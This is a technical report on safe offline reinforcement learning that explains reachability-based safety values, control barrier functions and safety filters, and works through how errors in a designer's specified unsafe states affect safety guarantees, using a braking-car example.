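# Safe offline reinforcement learning when people must specify the unsafe states

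## What the designer writes down and what has to be computed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the program observes a *state*, a description of the situation such as the position and speed of a car, and picks an *action*, such as a steering angle. The world then moves to a new state according to its *dynamics*, and the program receives a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to states, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks them a little more at every step.

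A reinforcement learning program ordinarily learns by trial and error, which is expensive with a robot and intolerable with a hospital patient. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses recorded data instead, so the learned policy is first tried out when it is deployed. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as finding the best policy one can from a static dataset of recorded steps. Each record holds a state, the action someone took, the reward and the state that followed. The *behaviour policy* is the policy followed by whoever took those actions, such as a physician or a human driver.

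To make a policy learned offline safe, a designer has to specify what counts as unsafe, and people can usually do that only in part. They may know which states are unsafe without knowing which are safe. How much an algorithm can compute from the designer's specification determines whether this partial knowledge is enough for a safety guarantee, and what happens to the guarantee if the knowledge is wrong.

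### Learning without trying things out

A policy is worth training only if it differs from the recorded behaviour, since otherwise copying that behaviour would be enough. Wherever the policy differs, the outcome has to be guessed. Levine and colleagues trace the central difficulty to *distributional shift*, which occurs when a model trained on the states and actions of one policy is used to evaluate those of another. States or actions unlike the recorded ones are *out of distribution*, and learned estimates for them are unreliable. *Coverage* is the extent to which the dataset contains the states the new policy would reach and the actions it would take.

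Unfamiliar states cause problems even for a learner that only copies recorded actions. Levine and colleagues restate a known result about a learner that is given the correct action for every recorded state and errs at a rate ε on states of that kind. Over a task of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. If the learner can collect corrections in the states it visits, the bound grows as Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, those terms are 10 mistakes and 0.1.

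Methods that estimate the value of actions can also overestimate actions that are missing from the dataset. Many compute an action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this "best" action may be one that nobody ever took in that state, with a high estimate only because the data contain no outcome to correct it. The error then spreads to the estimates for earlier states. Trying the action would reveal the error, but an agent that learns only from a fixed dataset can't try it.

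The usual remedy is pessimism about whatever the data do not show. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe its main forms: imitating the recorded actions, keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy, lowering the estimated value of unrecorded actions, and subtracting a penalty where a model is uncertain. None of these adds information about what the data leave out. Ni and colleagues note that when coverage is limited, many plausible environments agree on the observed data and differ beyond it. For example, a log of gentle driving is consistent with both a car that has good brakes and a car whose brakes fail under hard use. No algorithm can determine from the log alone which car it has, so a safety guarantee based on the log also needs an assumption that the log can't provide.

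### A limit on average harm, or no harm at all

Most research on safe reinforcement learning attaches a second number to each step, a *cost*, and works with a *constrained Markov decision process*. In its offline form, which *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) restates, the task is to

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ κ and D(π, π_β) ≤ ε.

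Here κ is a limit the designer picks, D measures how far the learned policy π departs from the behaviour policy π_β, and ε is now the tolerated departure. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026), the typical solution method multiplies cost by a weight and subtracts the result from reward. In effect, the policy can trade more harm for more reward, up to the limit.

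That limit applies to an average, so if a crash has a cost of 1 and κ is 0.01, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred satisfies it. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that this formulation suits soft constraints, such as those on wear or a robot's battery, but not tasks where no violation is acceptable. Those tasks need a never-fail requirement, under which no state in the trajectory may be a failure. This report is about never-fail guarantees and discusses expected-cost methods mainly for comparison.

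*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why setting κ to zero works badly as a bridge between the two. First, costs are never negative, so a zero limit requires the estimated cost to be exactly zero, which a learned estimate almost never is. Second, from some states every policy violates the requirement, so the optimisation has no solution there. One has to find those states first and treat them separately.

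### Trees, and cars that cannot miss them

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, offer a picture that keeps the relevant sets apart. A driver takes a car through a forest. The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened: the car is touching a tree. Now put the car two metres from a trunk at motorway speed. It has hit nothing yet, but no braking or steering will save it. That is a *doomed state*. The failure set together with all the doomed states is the *backward reachable tube*, and everything outside the tube is the *viable set*:

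viable set = { s : some policy keeps the trajectory from s out of the failure set at every time t ≥ 0 }.

Where wind or friction can interfere, Qadri and colleagues require the policy to succeed against the worst disturbance.

Terminology in this field is inconsistent and can mislead readers. Zheng and colleagues call states outside the viable set "infeasible". *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) uses "unsafe states" for states from which failure is unavoidable, while other authors use the term for the obstacles themselves.

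A tree's location doesn't depend on what is driving toward it, but the doomed states around it depend on the vehicle, its brakes, its steering and the ground under it. Qadri and colleagues therefore warn against using a learned tube on a system with different dynamics. People can often identify the failure set because they know what harm looks like, but to identify the doomed states they would have to work through every possible future of a particular machine. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that violates nothing now can still lead to a state where catastrophe is unavoidable.

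A designer will therefore probably draw the "safe" region as everything outside the failure set, perhaps with a margin that seemed generous. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that a constraint set taken from a problem's requirements is generally not *control invariant*, meaning that from some states inside it, no allowed sequence of actions keeps the system inside. If the region includes everything that is not a failure, those states are labeled safe even though failure is unavoidable from them.

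Experts make this mistake too. *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2022) studied a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, and its learned safe set implied a maximum safe angular speed for both. A hand-designed rule in the same comparison limited angular speed only while the system was tipping further over, and set no limit on a swing back toward upright. Designers can also be too cautious. Another method in the study grew its safe set from a small region supplied by the user, and the resulting set was tiny.

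All this assumes that people can describe failure. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give tailgating as an example of a failure that is hard to describe. People recognise it, but few could write down the gap at which it begins for each speed and road. The *true failure set*, the states people consider failures, can therefore differ from the *specified failure set*, the states covered by their written description. Every later calculation starts from the specified set.

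Still, a list of failures might be enough. Qadri and colleagues prove that maximising performance while never entering the failure set has the same solutions as maximising it while never entering the tube. A policy that never fails also never enters the tube, because any trajectory that enters it fails later. A policy that stays out of the tube never fails, because the tube contains the failure set. Given a correct failure set, the dynamics determine the rest of the tube.

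### Computing the tube: the safety value

To do the computation, one replaces yes-or-no membership with a number. The *margin function* ℓ(s) is negative in the specified failure set and larger the further a state is from it. In the forest it could be the gap between the car and the nearest tree, with overlap counting as negative. The *safety value* V(s) is the lowest margin that the best available policy will meet from s onward:

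V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t), starting from s₀ = s.

A state is viable when V(s) ≥ 0 and lies in the tube when V(s) < 0. Higher values are safer in this convention, but Zheng and colleagues use the opposite sign, which swaps minimum and maximum in their formulas.

No one has to search through whole policies to find V, because it satisfies a recursion. With s′ for the next state,

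V(s) = min( ℓ(s), max over actions of V(s′) ).

The worst moment of a journey is either now or later, and the policy can influence only what comes later. Suppose the gap is 4 metres, braking leads to a state of value 1, and accelerating leads to one of value −2. Then V(s) = min(4, max(1, −2)) = 1. If braking led to a state of value −0.5 instead, V(s) would be −0.5 and the car could not avoid a collision, despite the 4 metres of clearance. Unlike total reward, V(s) does not let good moments make up for bad ones.

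The recursion has false solutions. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, point out that setting V to the same sufficiently low number everywhere satisfies it, and failure then appears unavoidable from every state. A learning method that can settle on that answer is not much use, even though all false solutions err toward caution when the dynamics are deterministic. Any solution stays at or below ℓ, and from each state some action leads to a next state with at least as high a V. Taking those actions forever keeps the margin at or above the starting V, so the true safety value is at least that high.

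The standard repair, which later papers credit to Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, is a discounted form:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min( ℓ(s), max over actions of V(s′) ).

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. Applying the right-hand side to any two candidate functions reduces the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated application converges to a single solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that this solution approaches the undiscounted safety value as γ approaches 1.

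When γ is below 1, discounting can make an unsafe state look viable. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, observe that some discounted formulations achieve convergence by changing what the original calculation meant. For example, suppose every action from a state with ℓ(s) = 1 leads to a collision of value −0.1. The collision is unavoidable, but with γ = 0.9 the formula gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.01, so the state passes as viable. With γ = 0.99 the result is −0.089, which has the right sign. Since ℓ(s) is never below the minimum it partly replaces, discounting can only raise the value, so this error always makes states look safer than they are. El-Hajj and colleagues instead multiply the margin by a positive factor that decays with time, which preserves the margin's sign.

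The computation needed to solve for V exactly grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which is why researchers try to learn V from samples. With offline data, the maximum over actions causes the same problem as before, because overrating a single action that is missing from the data can make a state look viable when failure is already unavoidable.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

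Control engineers have another way to describe a region that a system can stay inside. A *control barrier function* B is non-negative on such a region, C, and comes with a rule for choosing actions. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u when the action is u. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require that at every x in a region containing C some permitted u satisfies

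∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + κ(B(x)) ≥ 0.

The expression before "+ κ" is the rate at which B changes along the trajectory. The function κ (unrelated to the cost limit above) is strictly increasing, with κ(0) = 0. So B may fall quickly while it is large, must fall more slowly as it nears zero, and may not fall at all at zero. Ames and colleagues prove that any controller that obeys the inequality, and whose output does not jump as the state changes, makes C *forward invariant*, meaning that a trajectory that starts in C stays in C. The inequality does not guarantee that C leaves out every true failure.

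A *safety filter* sits between a policy and the machine. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes it as a supervisor that monitors the system and adjusts planned actions when necessary to prevent catastrophic failure. With a barrier function in hand, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each moment:

choose the permitted u that minimises ‖u − u_ref‖², subject to the inequality above,

where u_ref is the action that the policy proposed. A proposal that already satisfies the inequality goes through unchanged. Since the inequality is linear in u, the problem is a quadratic program, a type that computers solve fast enough for real-time control.

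Permitted actions are limited, for example by the maximum force of the brakes, so sometimes none of them satisfies the inequality. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this conflict between safety and actuator limits, which can leave the quadratic program without a solution. Using the margin function as B can cause this problem, because C then includes doomed states. Tayal and colleagues build on an earlier proposal to use a safety value as the barrier, so that C contains only states from which the system can stay safe. A designer can therefore rarely just write down a valid barrier function, because finding one means finding at least part of the viable set.

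### Four things that "guarantee" can mean

Authors in this literature attach the word to claims of very different strength.

- Exact invariance is a proof that no trajectory starting in C ever leaves it. The proof needs the barrier inequality to hold at every state it covers, and trained networks seldom come with that assurance. Tayal and colleagues, for example, prove a one-step version for an idealised setting with no learning or approximation error. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) aims at exact invariance from data and contrasts this with methods that only approximate the safe set or give probabilities.
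- A probability bound limits the chance that the system fails or that the learned filter is wrong. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, describe one route to it: run the filter, label the new trajectories, retrain, and repeat until the training states match those of deployment. Classic statistical bounds then apply. Learning from a fixed dataset rules out that loop.
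- A bound on the training data concerns the records themselves, such as how much unsafe behaviour they can contain. It reaches the deployed policy only through some further assumption about coverage and about what the policy learned.
- A measured violation rate is a count of failures in test runs. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) insists that finite experiments can reveal failures but do not establish forward invariance.

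It helps to check which of these an author means. Zheng and colleagues write that theirs is the only method that can "guarantee safety satisfaction in all tasks", but their support for this is a rate measured in benchmark evaluations. Adding a penalty for barrier violations to the training loss encourages safe behaviour, as *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* points out, but leaves the unsafe actions available. Even a correct proof of invariance covers only the failure set the designer specified, so if the designer left out a tree, the car can still hit it.

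## A braking car: what can be guaranteed, and what a wrong unsafe set does

A car drives straight at a wall. Its state has two numbers, the distance d to the wall and the speed v toward it, and the driver can brake at any rate up to a. The designer specifies only that hitting the wall is a failure, so the margin function is the gap, ℓ = d. This example is small enough that we can compute the safety value exactly and then introduce mistakes one at a time. The numbers for the car and the short proofs come from elementary mechanics and the definitions above, not from a paper. Published results appear under their authors' names.

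### A correct failure set and exact dynamics are enough

Full braking stops the car after v²/(2a) metres, and no other action leaves a larger gap. The safety value is therefore

V = d − v²/(2a),

where a negative number is how far past the wall's surface the car would have come to rest. At 10 m/s with a = 5 m/s², stopping takes 10 m. A car 12 m away has a safety value of 2. A car 8 m away has a value of −2 and is doomed, even though the road in front of it is clear.

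Under full braking, d and v²/(2a) shrink by the same amount, so V stays constant. Any gentler action lowers it. The rule for staying safe is therefore to choose, from a state with V ≥ 0, only actions that lead to another state with V ≥ 0. Full braking is always such an action, so the rule always allows at least one. The gap is never smaller than V, so a car that follows the rule never hits the wall. Among the allowed actions, the policy can choose whichever earns the most reward.

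The safe set, d ≥ v²/(2a), came from the calculation, not from the designer. The same proof works for any system in which the recursion for V holds and a best action exists, because V(s) is never higher than the value of the best next state.

V also works as a barrier function. With κ(V) = V, the barrier inequality limits the car's acceleration u to

u ≤ a(V/v − 1).

At 10 m/s, the car may hold its speed when it is 20 m from the wall, must brake at 4 m/s² or harder at 12 m, and must brake fully at 10 m. If the designer used the gap itself as the barrier function, the inequality would be d − v ≥ 0, which doesn't contain the action. At 8 m and 10 m/s, this inequality fails whatever the driver does.

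In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) give the general result that a specified model and failure set are enough to compute the safe set. The designer doesn't need to supply distances either. In *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) use a running score that is zero outside a target set and negative inside it. They prove that a controller can reach the target from exactly those states where the optimal total score is negative. Their derivation is for a controller trying to reach the target, but they note that replacing the minimum over actions with a maximum gives the avoidance version.

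Knowing the dynamics exactly is a strong condition, though. Suppose the calculation uses a = 5 m/s² but the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². At 10 m/s the car starts full braking 10 m from the wall, needs 12.5 m to stop, and hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The error in V is v²/40, which is 2.5 m at 10 m/s and 10 m at 20 m/s, so a margin that is large enough in town is far too small on a motorway.

### What a log of gentle braking cannot settle

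Suppose the gentle-driving log from the earlier example covers every relevant distance and speed without noise, but its driver never braked harder than 2 m/s². The log fits both car A, which can brake at 5 m/s², and car B, which never brakes harder than 2 m/s², however hard the driver presses the pedal. At 10 m/s and 15 m from the wall, the safety value is 5 for car A and −10 for car B.

A learning algorithm receives the same input in both cases, so it produces the same policy and certificate (or, if it uses random numbers, produces each possible policy and certificate with the same probability). If the certificate covers the state at 15 m, it is false for car B, and if it doesn't, it leaves out a state that car A could handle. Adding another million records of gentle driving would not solve this problem.

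A certificate that relies only on braking found in the log is true for both cars. With a = 2, the car at 10 m/s must stay at least 25 m away. Because V is a maximum over actions, computing it from logged actions alone never gives a value above the true one. This guarantee requires the log to determine what those actions do in every state the manoeuvre passes through, down to standstill.

Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) give a general form of this argument in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*. They call data *informative* for a property if every system consistent with the data has that property. For control, they require a single controller that achieves the objective on every consistent system. The data need not identify the system. For example, the gentle log leaves the maximum braking rate unknown, but it is enough to prove that a car at 10 m/s can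 stop within 30 m.

Outside knowledge helps by ruling out systems that the data alone would allow. According to *Informativity of Data-Knowledge Pairs for Lyapunov Equations* (2026), one can deduce a property of the true system if and only if it holds for every system that fits both the data and the prior knowledge. If the manufacturer guarantees braking of at least 4 m/s², the required distance at 10 m/s falls from 25 m to 12.5 m. The shorter distance can be relied on only if the manufacturer's guarantee is correct.

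*Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (2026) adds a weaker notion, which requires only that at least one consistent system has the property. If none does, the data are enough to prove that the true system lacks it. If tyre grip limits any car's braking to 10 m/s², then at 10 m/s every car closer than 5 m is doomed and, given the manufacturer's guarantee, every car beyond 12.5 m is viable. Between 5 and 12.5 m, the available knowledge doesn't determine whether a car is doomed or viable, so a cautious algorithm has to treat those states as doomed.

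*On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) identifies the loss from this caution as the gap between the best policy overall and the best policy the data support. Its proof uses an artificial environment in which every unsupported action leads to a dummy state with a small negative reward. The safety equivalent would be to treat every unlogged action as a crash, which gives the 25 m rule for the car.

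Even good coverage of the best policy may not be enough. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs environments with two first moves. One leads to a place where the log contains the rewarding action, and the other leads to a place where the reward depends on which of two unlogged actions the learner chooses. The log covers the best policy well, but the learner still has to work out which first move leads to the covered place. This takes a very large number of records if there are many states and the two moves yield almost the same reward. The result concerns reward, not safety, but the same obstacle would face a learner trying to stay where its certificate holds.

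### Marking too much and marking too little

From here on, we assume that the dynamics are known and the designer's failure set is wrong. If the specified failure set contains the true one, any trajectory that avoids the specified set also avoids the true set. Marking extra states as unsafe therefore preserves the guarantee, but it shrinks the viable set because fewer policies avoid a larger failure set.

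Marking too many states as unsafe can make the task impossible. For example, a robot 2 m wide has to pass through a 2.4 m gap, which leaves 0.2 m on each side. If the designer marks an extra 0.3 m on each side as unsafe, the specified gap is only 1.8 m wide, so the resulting policy is safe but can't take the robot through.

Over-marking can also remove the guarantee from the system's current state. Suppose the car is 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the designer has drawn the wall 1 m too close. The computed value is −0.5, so the car is classed as unable to stop in time, although full braking would stop it half a metre short of the real wall. The proof doesn't cover starting states with negative values. A policy that falls back on the action with the highest V will brake and stop in time, but a filter whose optimisation has no solution might output any action.

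Leaving out unsafe states causes the opposite problem. As with the tree left out of the forest, the guarantee still holds for the set that was specified, but it doesn't cover the missing states.

Omitting a failure state from the specified set does no harm if the state is in that set's backward reachable tube, because a policy with the guarantee already avoids the whole tube. For example, a designer might forget to specify that being within 1 m of the wall at 8 m/s is a failure. The car can't stop in time from there, so the policy already avoids that state. The guarantee covers every true failure if each one is either in the specified set or a state from which the car can't avoid entering that set.

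### How far a misplaced wall shifts the safety value

Set inclusion doesn't cover a specification that is slightly wrong in both directions, leaving out some unsafe states and including some safe ones. That case requires a bound on the size of the error. Let ℓ be the correct margin function and ℓ̂ the one the designer wrote, and suppose they differ by at most ε in every state. Then the safety values V and V̂ also differ by at most ε.

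The proof starts with a single trajectory, along which the lowest value of ℓ̂ is at most ε above the lowest value of ℓ. This holds for every policy's trajectory, so the best value any policy can achieve is also at most ε higher under ℓ̂, which gives V̂ ≤ V + ε. Swapping ℓ and ℓ̂ gives V ≤ V̂ + ε.

The remedy is for the policy to keep V̂ ≥ ε instead of V̂ ≥ 0. Then V ≥ 0, and the guarantee again applies to the true failure set. The same margin works for a journey of any length, because V depends only on the worst moment and small errors do not accumulate. By contrast, an error of ε at every step can shift a discounted sum of costs by ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99.

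Now suppose the designer draws the wall 1 m too far away, so ε = 1. A policy that brakes as late as it can while still stopping at the drawn wall will hit the real wall 1 m before that point, at √(2 × 5 × 1), or about 3.2 m/s, whatever the car's original speed. Better brakes make the impact worse, because a car that can brake at 8 m/s² starts braking later and hits the wall at 4 m/s. Requiring V̂ ≥ 1 prevents the collision in both cases.

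A margin can handle imprecise boundaries, but not an obstacle that the designer leaves out altogether. If the designer omits a bollard 20 m in front of the wall, the written margin at the bollard is 20 and the true one is zero or less, so ε is at least 20. Requiring V̂ ≥ 20 would stop the car in time, but it would also keep every car out of the last 20 m of road, even where there is no bollard. The designer also couldn't know to choose 20, since anyone who knew where the bollard stood would have included it in the unsafe set. If the forgotten obstacle could be anywhere, ε is as large as the largest gap on the map and no state satisfies the requirement.

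### Learning errors can grow a hundredfold

So far the safety value has been exact for whatever failure set the designer wrote. An algorithm that learns it from samples makes errors of its own. Suppose each update of the discounted recursion is off by at most δ in any state. The update shrinks the existing error by a factor γ and then adds up to δ, so in the long run the error can reach

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

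With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives this bound for the value function its method learns for the task. The bound also applies to the safety value, for the same reason.

The designer's error ε does not grow in this way, even in the discounted recursion. There the margin enters as an average over time, with weights that add up to 1, so an error of ε in the margin changes the value by at most ε. A learning error, however, enters at every step with full weight, so an error of a centimetre per update might become an error of a metre in the value.

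The bound describes the worst case, in which all errors point in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, but offline learning is known to overrate actions that are missing from the data, which produces errors that point in the same direction.

### Safe and unsafe labels without distances

Designers often can't supply a distance and can only say whether a state is a failure. In that case, they can assign failures a margin of −1 and all other states +1. With exact dynamics and no discount, V still identifies the tube exactly, because it is −1 inside the tube and +1 outside.

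Discounting changes that. Suppose a state is doomed and the best policy can delay the failure by n steps. At the failure V is −1. Each step back from it replaces V by (1 − γ) + γV, so the value n steps ahead is

V = 1 − 2γⁿ.

With γ = 0.99, this value is −0.81 ten steps before the failure and −0.21 fifty steps before. It turns positive at 69 steps, so a doomed state 69 or more steps before the failure scores as safe. If the car's controller acts 50 times a second, 69 steps last 1.38 seconds. At 10 m/s, all the doomed states between about 9.04 and 10 m from the wall are then classified as viable. These are the doomed states nearest the boundary, where the policy most needs correct classifications.

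*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses two-valued labels like these. Its theorem that the method recognises doomed states holds only for "large enough" γ. Its bound for an imperfect dynamics model contains γ raised to the number of steps until the violation. With labels of ±1 and no model error, this bound reduces to the formula above.

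Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the threshold from 69 steps to 693, but it also raises the worst-case learning error from 100δ to 1,000δ. Learning error can in turn lower the threshold. With γ = 0.99, if every update before the failure overestimates by 0.01, doomed states begin to pass as safe at 41 steps instead of 69. Changing the failure label from −1 to −100 raises the threshold to 460 steps, but a wrong label then does about fifty times as much damage.

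The sign-preserving discount of El-Hajj and colleagues avoids the false positives in principle. In this example it gives a viable state the value 0 and a doomed state the value −γⁿ, where n is the number of steps before the failure, so the exact values always have the right sign. But 500 steps before a failure the value is −0.007, and a learned estimate would need an error smaller than 0.007 to get the sign right.

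*λ-Reachability* measured how often learned values miss coming failures on a simulated humanoid robot whose controller was already trained. A value function learned with the discounted recursion, with γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99 during training, rated 49 to 60 per cent of the states that led to failure as safe, depending on the task. Discounting was probably not the main reason, because a variant with one-step updates and effectively no discount did about as badly, at 47 to 60 per cent. The paper attributes this to slow propagation, since each update passes information about a failure back by only one step. Its own method looks many steps ahead along recorded trajectories and reduced the rate to between 0.2 and 6.5 per cent. On the real robot the rates were 20 and 31 per cent in the two tasks tested, so looking ahead helped less where the measurements were noisy.

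Two-valued labels also make the margin remedy useless. If the designer misses one failure state, ℓ̂ is +1 there instead of −1, so ε is 2. V̂ is then +1 instead of −1 at every state that was doomed only because of that failure. The bound on V still holds, but the remedy would require V̂ ≥ 2, and no state scores above 1. A wall drawn a centimetre too far away gives the same ε as a wall left out, because the labels don't record how close a state is to failure. With distances in metres, the misplaced wall would give an error of 0.01.

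### Tightening the constraint to absorb learning error

A learned certificate can still carry a guarantee if its error stays within a known bound that doesn't grow over time. He and colleagues prove such a result, called error-to-state safety. Their certificate is a *state-action control barrier function*, Q(s, a), which is non-negative when action a is admissible in state s. From every state in the safe set, some permitted action must have Q ≥ 0, and every such action must keep the system in the set. An ordinary barrier function needs a model to predict where an action leads, but Q has that prediction built in, so the filter can run without a model.

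In the version learned from an expert controller, training produces Q and a second function q that scores states. Two conditions link them, and each may fail by up to ε, here the learning error. First, the expert's action satisfies Q ≥ βq − ε, where β is a number below 1 that the designer picks. Second, every action satisfies q(s′) ≥ Q − ε, where s′ is the next state.

Because of the errors, there may be states in which no action has Q ≥ 0. He and colleagues therefore relax the filter so that the expert's action always passes, and make up for this by tightening the constraint. Let the state score fall as low as −m. The expert's action then has Q ≥ −(βm + ε), so that becomes the filter's threshold. Any action that passes leads to a state with q ≥ −(βm + 2ε). The score stays above −m forever if m = βm + 2ε, which gives

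m = 2ε/(1 − β).

If training also ensures that the true margin is at least q + m everywhere, the system never violates the original constraint. The factor 1/(1 − β) plays the same role as 1/(1 − γ) above, but the designer can choose β without distorting what the certificate means. The tightening is 2.2ε at β = 0.1, but it would be 200ε at β = 0.99, which might leave no permitted states.

He and colleagues tried this on a simulated vehicle among four obstacles. With β = 0.1, the conditions held at all training samples for ε = 0.083, which requires a tightening of 0.184, and they used 0.2. A statistical bound extends the check from the samples to the whole region, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The tightening is a form of over-marking. Because the same 0.2 applies to every constraint, the permitted speeds narrow from 0–1 to 0.2–0.8, and a parked vehicle counts as a failure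 in the tightened problem.

Their proof does not cover the version of the filter they train by reinforcement learning. That version solves the recursion without a discount (β = 1), and its learning error could be unbounded. But it found the larger safe set, and they chose it for their statistical comparison. In tests from 141 starting states, a controller that ignored obstacles stayed within the constraints in 58 per cent of runs on its own and in all runs with this filter. The filter raised the rate for a second controller, trained without safety constraints, from 71 to 96 per cent.

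The experiment's data also had much better coverage than most offline datasets. The expert's trajectories started from 10,000 random states, including some that violated the constraints, and the reinforcement learning version used a million randomly sampled state-action pairs. He and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data inevitably involves violations, so they suggest using a simulator. With only a fixed log of careful driving, nobody could check the second condition for actions the driver never took.

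Their ε measures how well the certificate fits the constraint as written. If the written constraint may overstate the margin by a known amount, the designer can tighten it by that much more. But if the constraint omits an obstacle, the tightened constraint omits it too.

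## A label on every state: barrier functions trained on safe and unsafe examples

Of the eight cases, this one requires the most input from the designer. Someone labels every recorded state safe or unsafe, and a neural network learns a barrier function from the labels. As noted earlier, people tend to call everything outside the failure set safe, which gives every doomed state the wrong label. If "safe" meant viable instead, the labels would already trace the boundary of the tube, and nobody would have to compute it.

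Tabbara and Sibai propose conservative control barrier functions for this setting. Their datasets mix safe and unsafe trajectories. They assume the dynamics are unknown, so they also train a model to predict the next state from the current state and action. Their safety filter relies on that model.

### Six terms in one loss

Training adjusts the network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from meeting a set of requirements. Write [z]₊ for the larger of z and 0, and

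R(x, u) = ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + γB(x)

for the left-hand side of the barrier inequality. Here f and g come from the learned model, and γ is a fixed rate, not a discount factor. The filter allows an action when R ≥ 0. The loss is a weighted sum of six averages, in which each ε is a small positive number that the designer picks:

- The safe term, [ε − B(x)]₊, covers states labelled safe. It is zero once B is at least ε there.
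- The unsafe term, [ε + B(x)]₊, covers states labelled unsafe and is zero once B is −ε or lower.
- The ascent term, [ε − R(x, u)]₊, covers recorded steps that end in a safe state. It trains the filter to allow those actions.
- The descent term, [ε + R(x, u)]₊, covers recorded steps that end in an unsafe state and trains the filter to block those actions.
- The smoothness term, |B(x′) − B(x)|, discourages large jumps between one state and the next.
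- The conservative term, τ ln Σ exp(B(x′ᵥ)/τ), lowers B at states the policy has probably never visited. The sum runs over the next states that the model predicts for randomly drawn actions.

According to Tabbara and Sibai, earlier methods used only the safe, unsafe and ascent terms. They call a network trained without the conservative term a plain neural barrier function.

The conservative term adapts an idea from conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. The expression is a soft maximum, which approaches the highest of the scores as τ shrinks. With τ = 0.7, if two predicted states score 0.4 and −0.3, about 73 per cent of the downward push goes to the first. The term therefore mainly lowers the score of whichever unfamiliar state looks safest, which is the one most likely to mislead a filter. It makes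 unfamiliar states score lower than familiar ones, but it doesn't label them unsafe, and their scores can stay positive.

Tabbara and Sibai didn't use all six loss terms in any of their four test tasks. They left out the descent and smoothness terms in one task, only smoothness in another, and only descent in the other two, so their results don't show how the full loss performs.

### The loss can't find doomed states

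If the car from the earlier example brakes fully from 8 m at 10 m/s, it still hits the wall. A designer who labels by contact marks every state before the impact as safe. B can then stay at a constant positive value until the wall and drop below zero there, which makes the safe and unsafe terms zero. If the constant is large enough, the ascent term is also zero because R equals γB, and the steep drop at the end satisfies the descent term. Yet B is not a barrier function, because no permitted action satisfies the inequality in the last state before the wall, and no term in the loss tests for this. The recursion for the safety value would have carried the failure back to the 8 m state, but this loss leaves the designer's labels unchanged.

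So the labels have to mean "viable" and "not viable" from the start, and whether they do depends on the task. In the simplest task, a point moves in a plane toward a goal and must avoid a round obstacle. Tabbara and Sibai label a state safe if its distance from the obstacle's centre is at least the radius plus 3, and unsafe if the distance is no more than the radius. They leave the states between these distances out of training. Labels based on position alone are correct here because the controller sets the point's velocity directly, so the point can stop or turn at once and practically every state outside the obstacle is viable.

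The band still helps because B has to fall from 0.2 to −0.2 somewhere, and the band lets it do so over 3 units instead of across a line. The band would matter more with a heavier vehicle, because the doomed states lie next to the obstacle and leaving them out avoids labeling them safe. But a band of fixed width fits only one speed. For the car, 3 m covers the stopping distance up to about 5.5 m/s. At 10 m/s, every state between 3 and 10 m from the wall is doomed but would be labeled safe.

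A second version of the task replaces the position with a small image taken from above. In this version, Tabbara and Sibai label the whole band unsafe, which labels some safe states unsafe and gives the filter a safety margin. The other two tasks, Swimmer and Hopper, use simulated robots that must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. These tasks have no band. A state is labeled unsafe above the limit and safe below it, so a state can be labeled safe even if the robot is about to exceed the limit and can't slow down in time.

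### Calling unlikely actions unsafe

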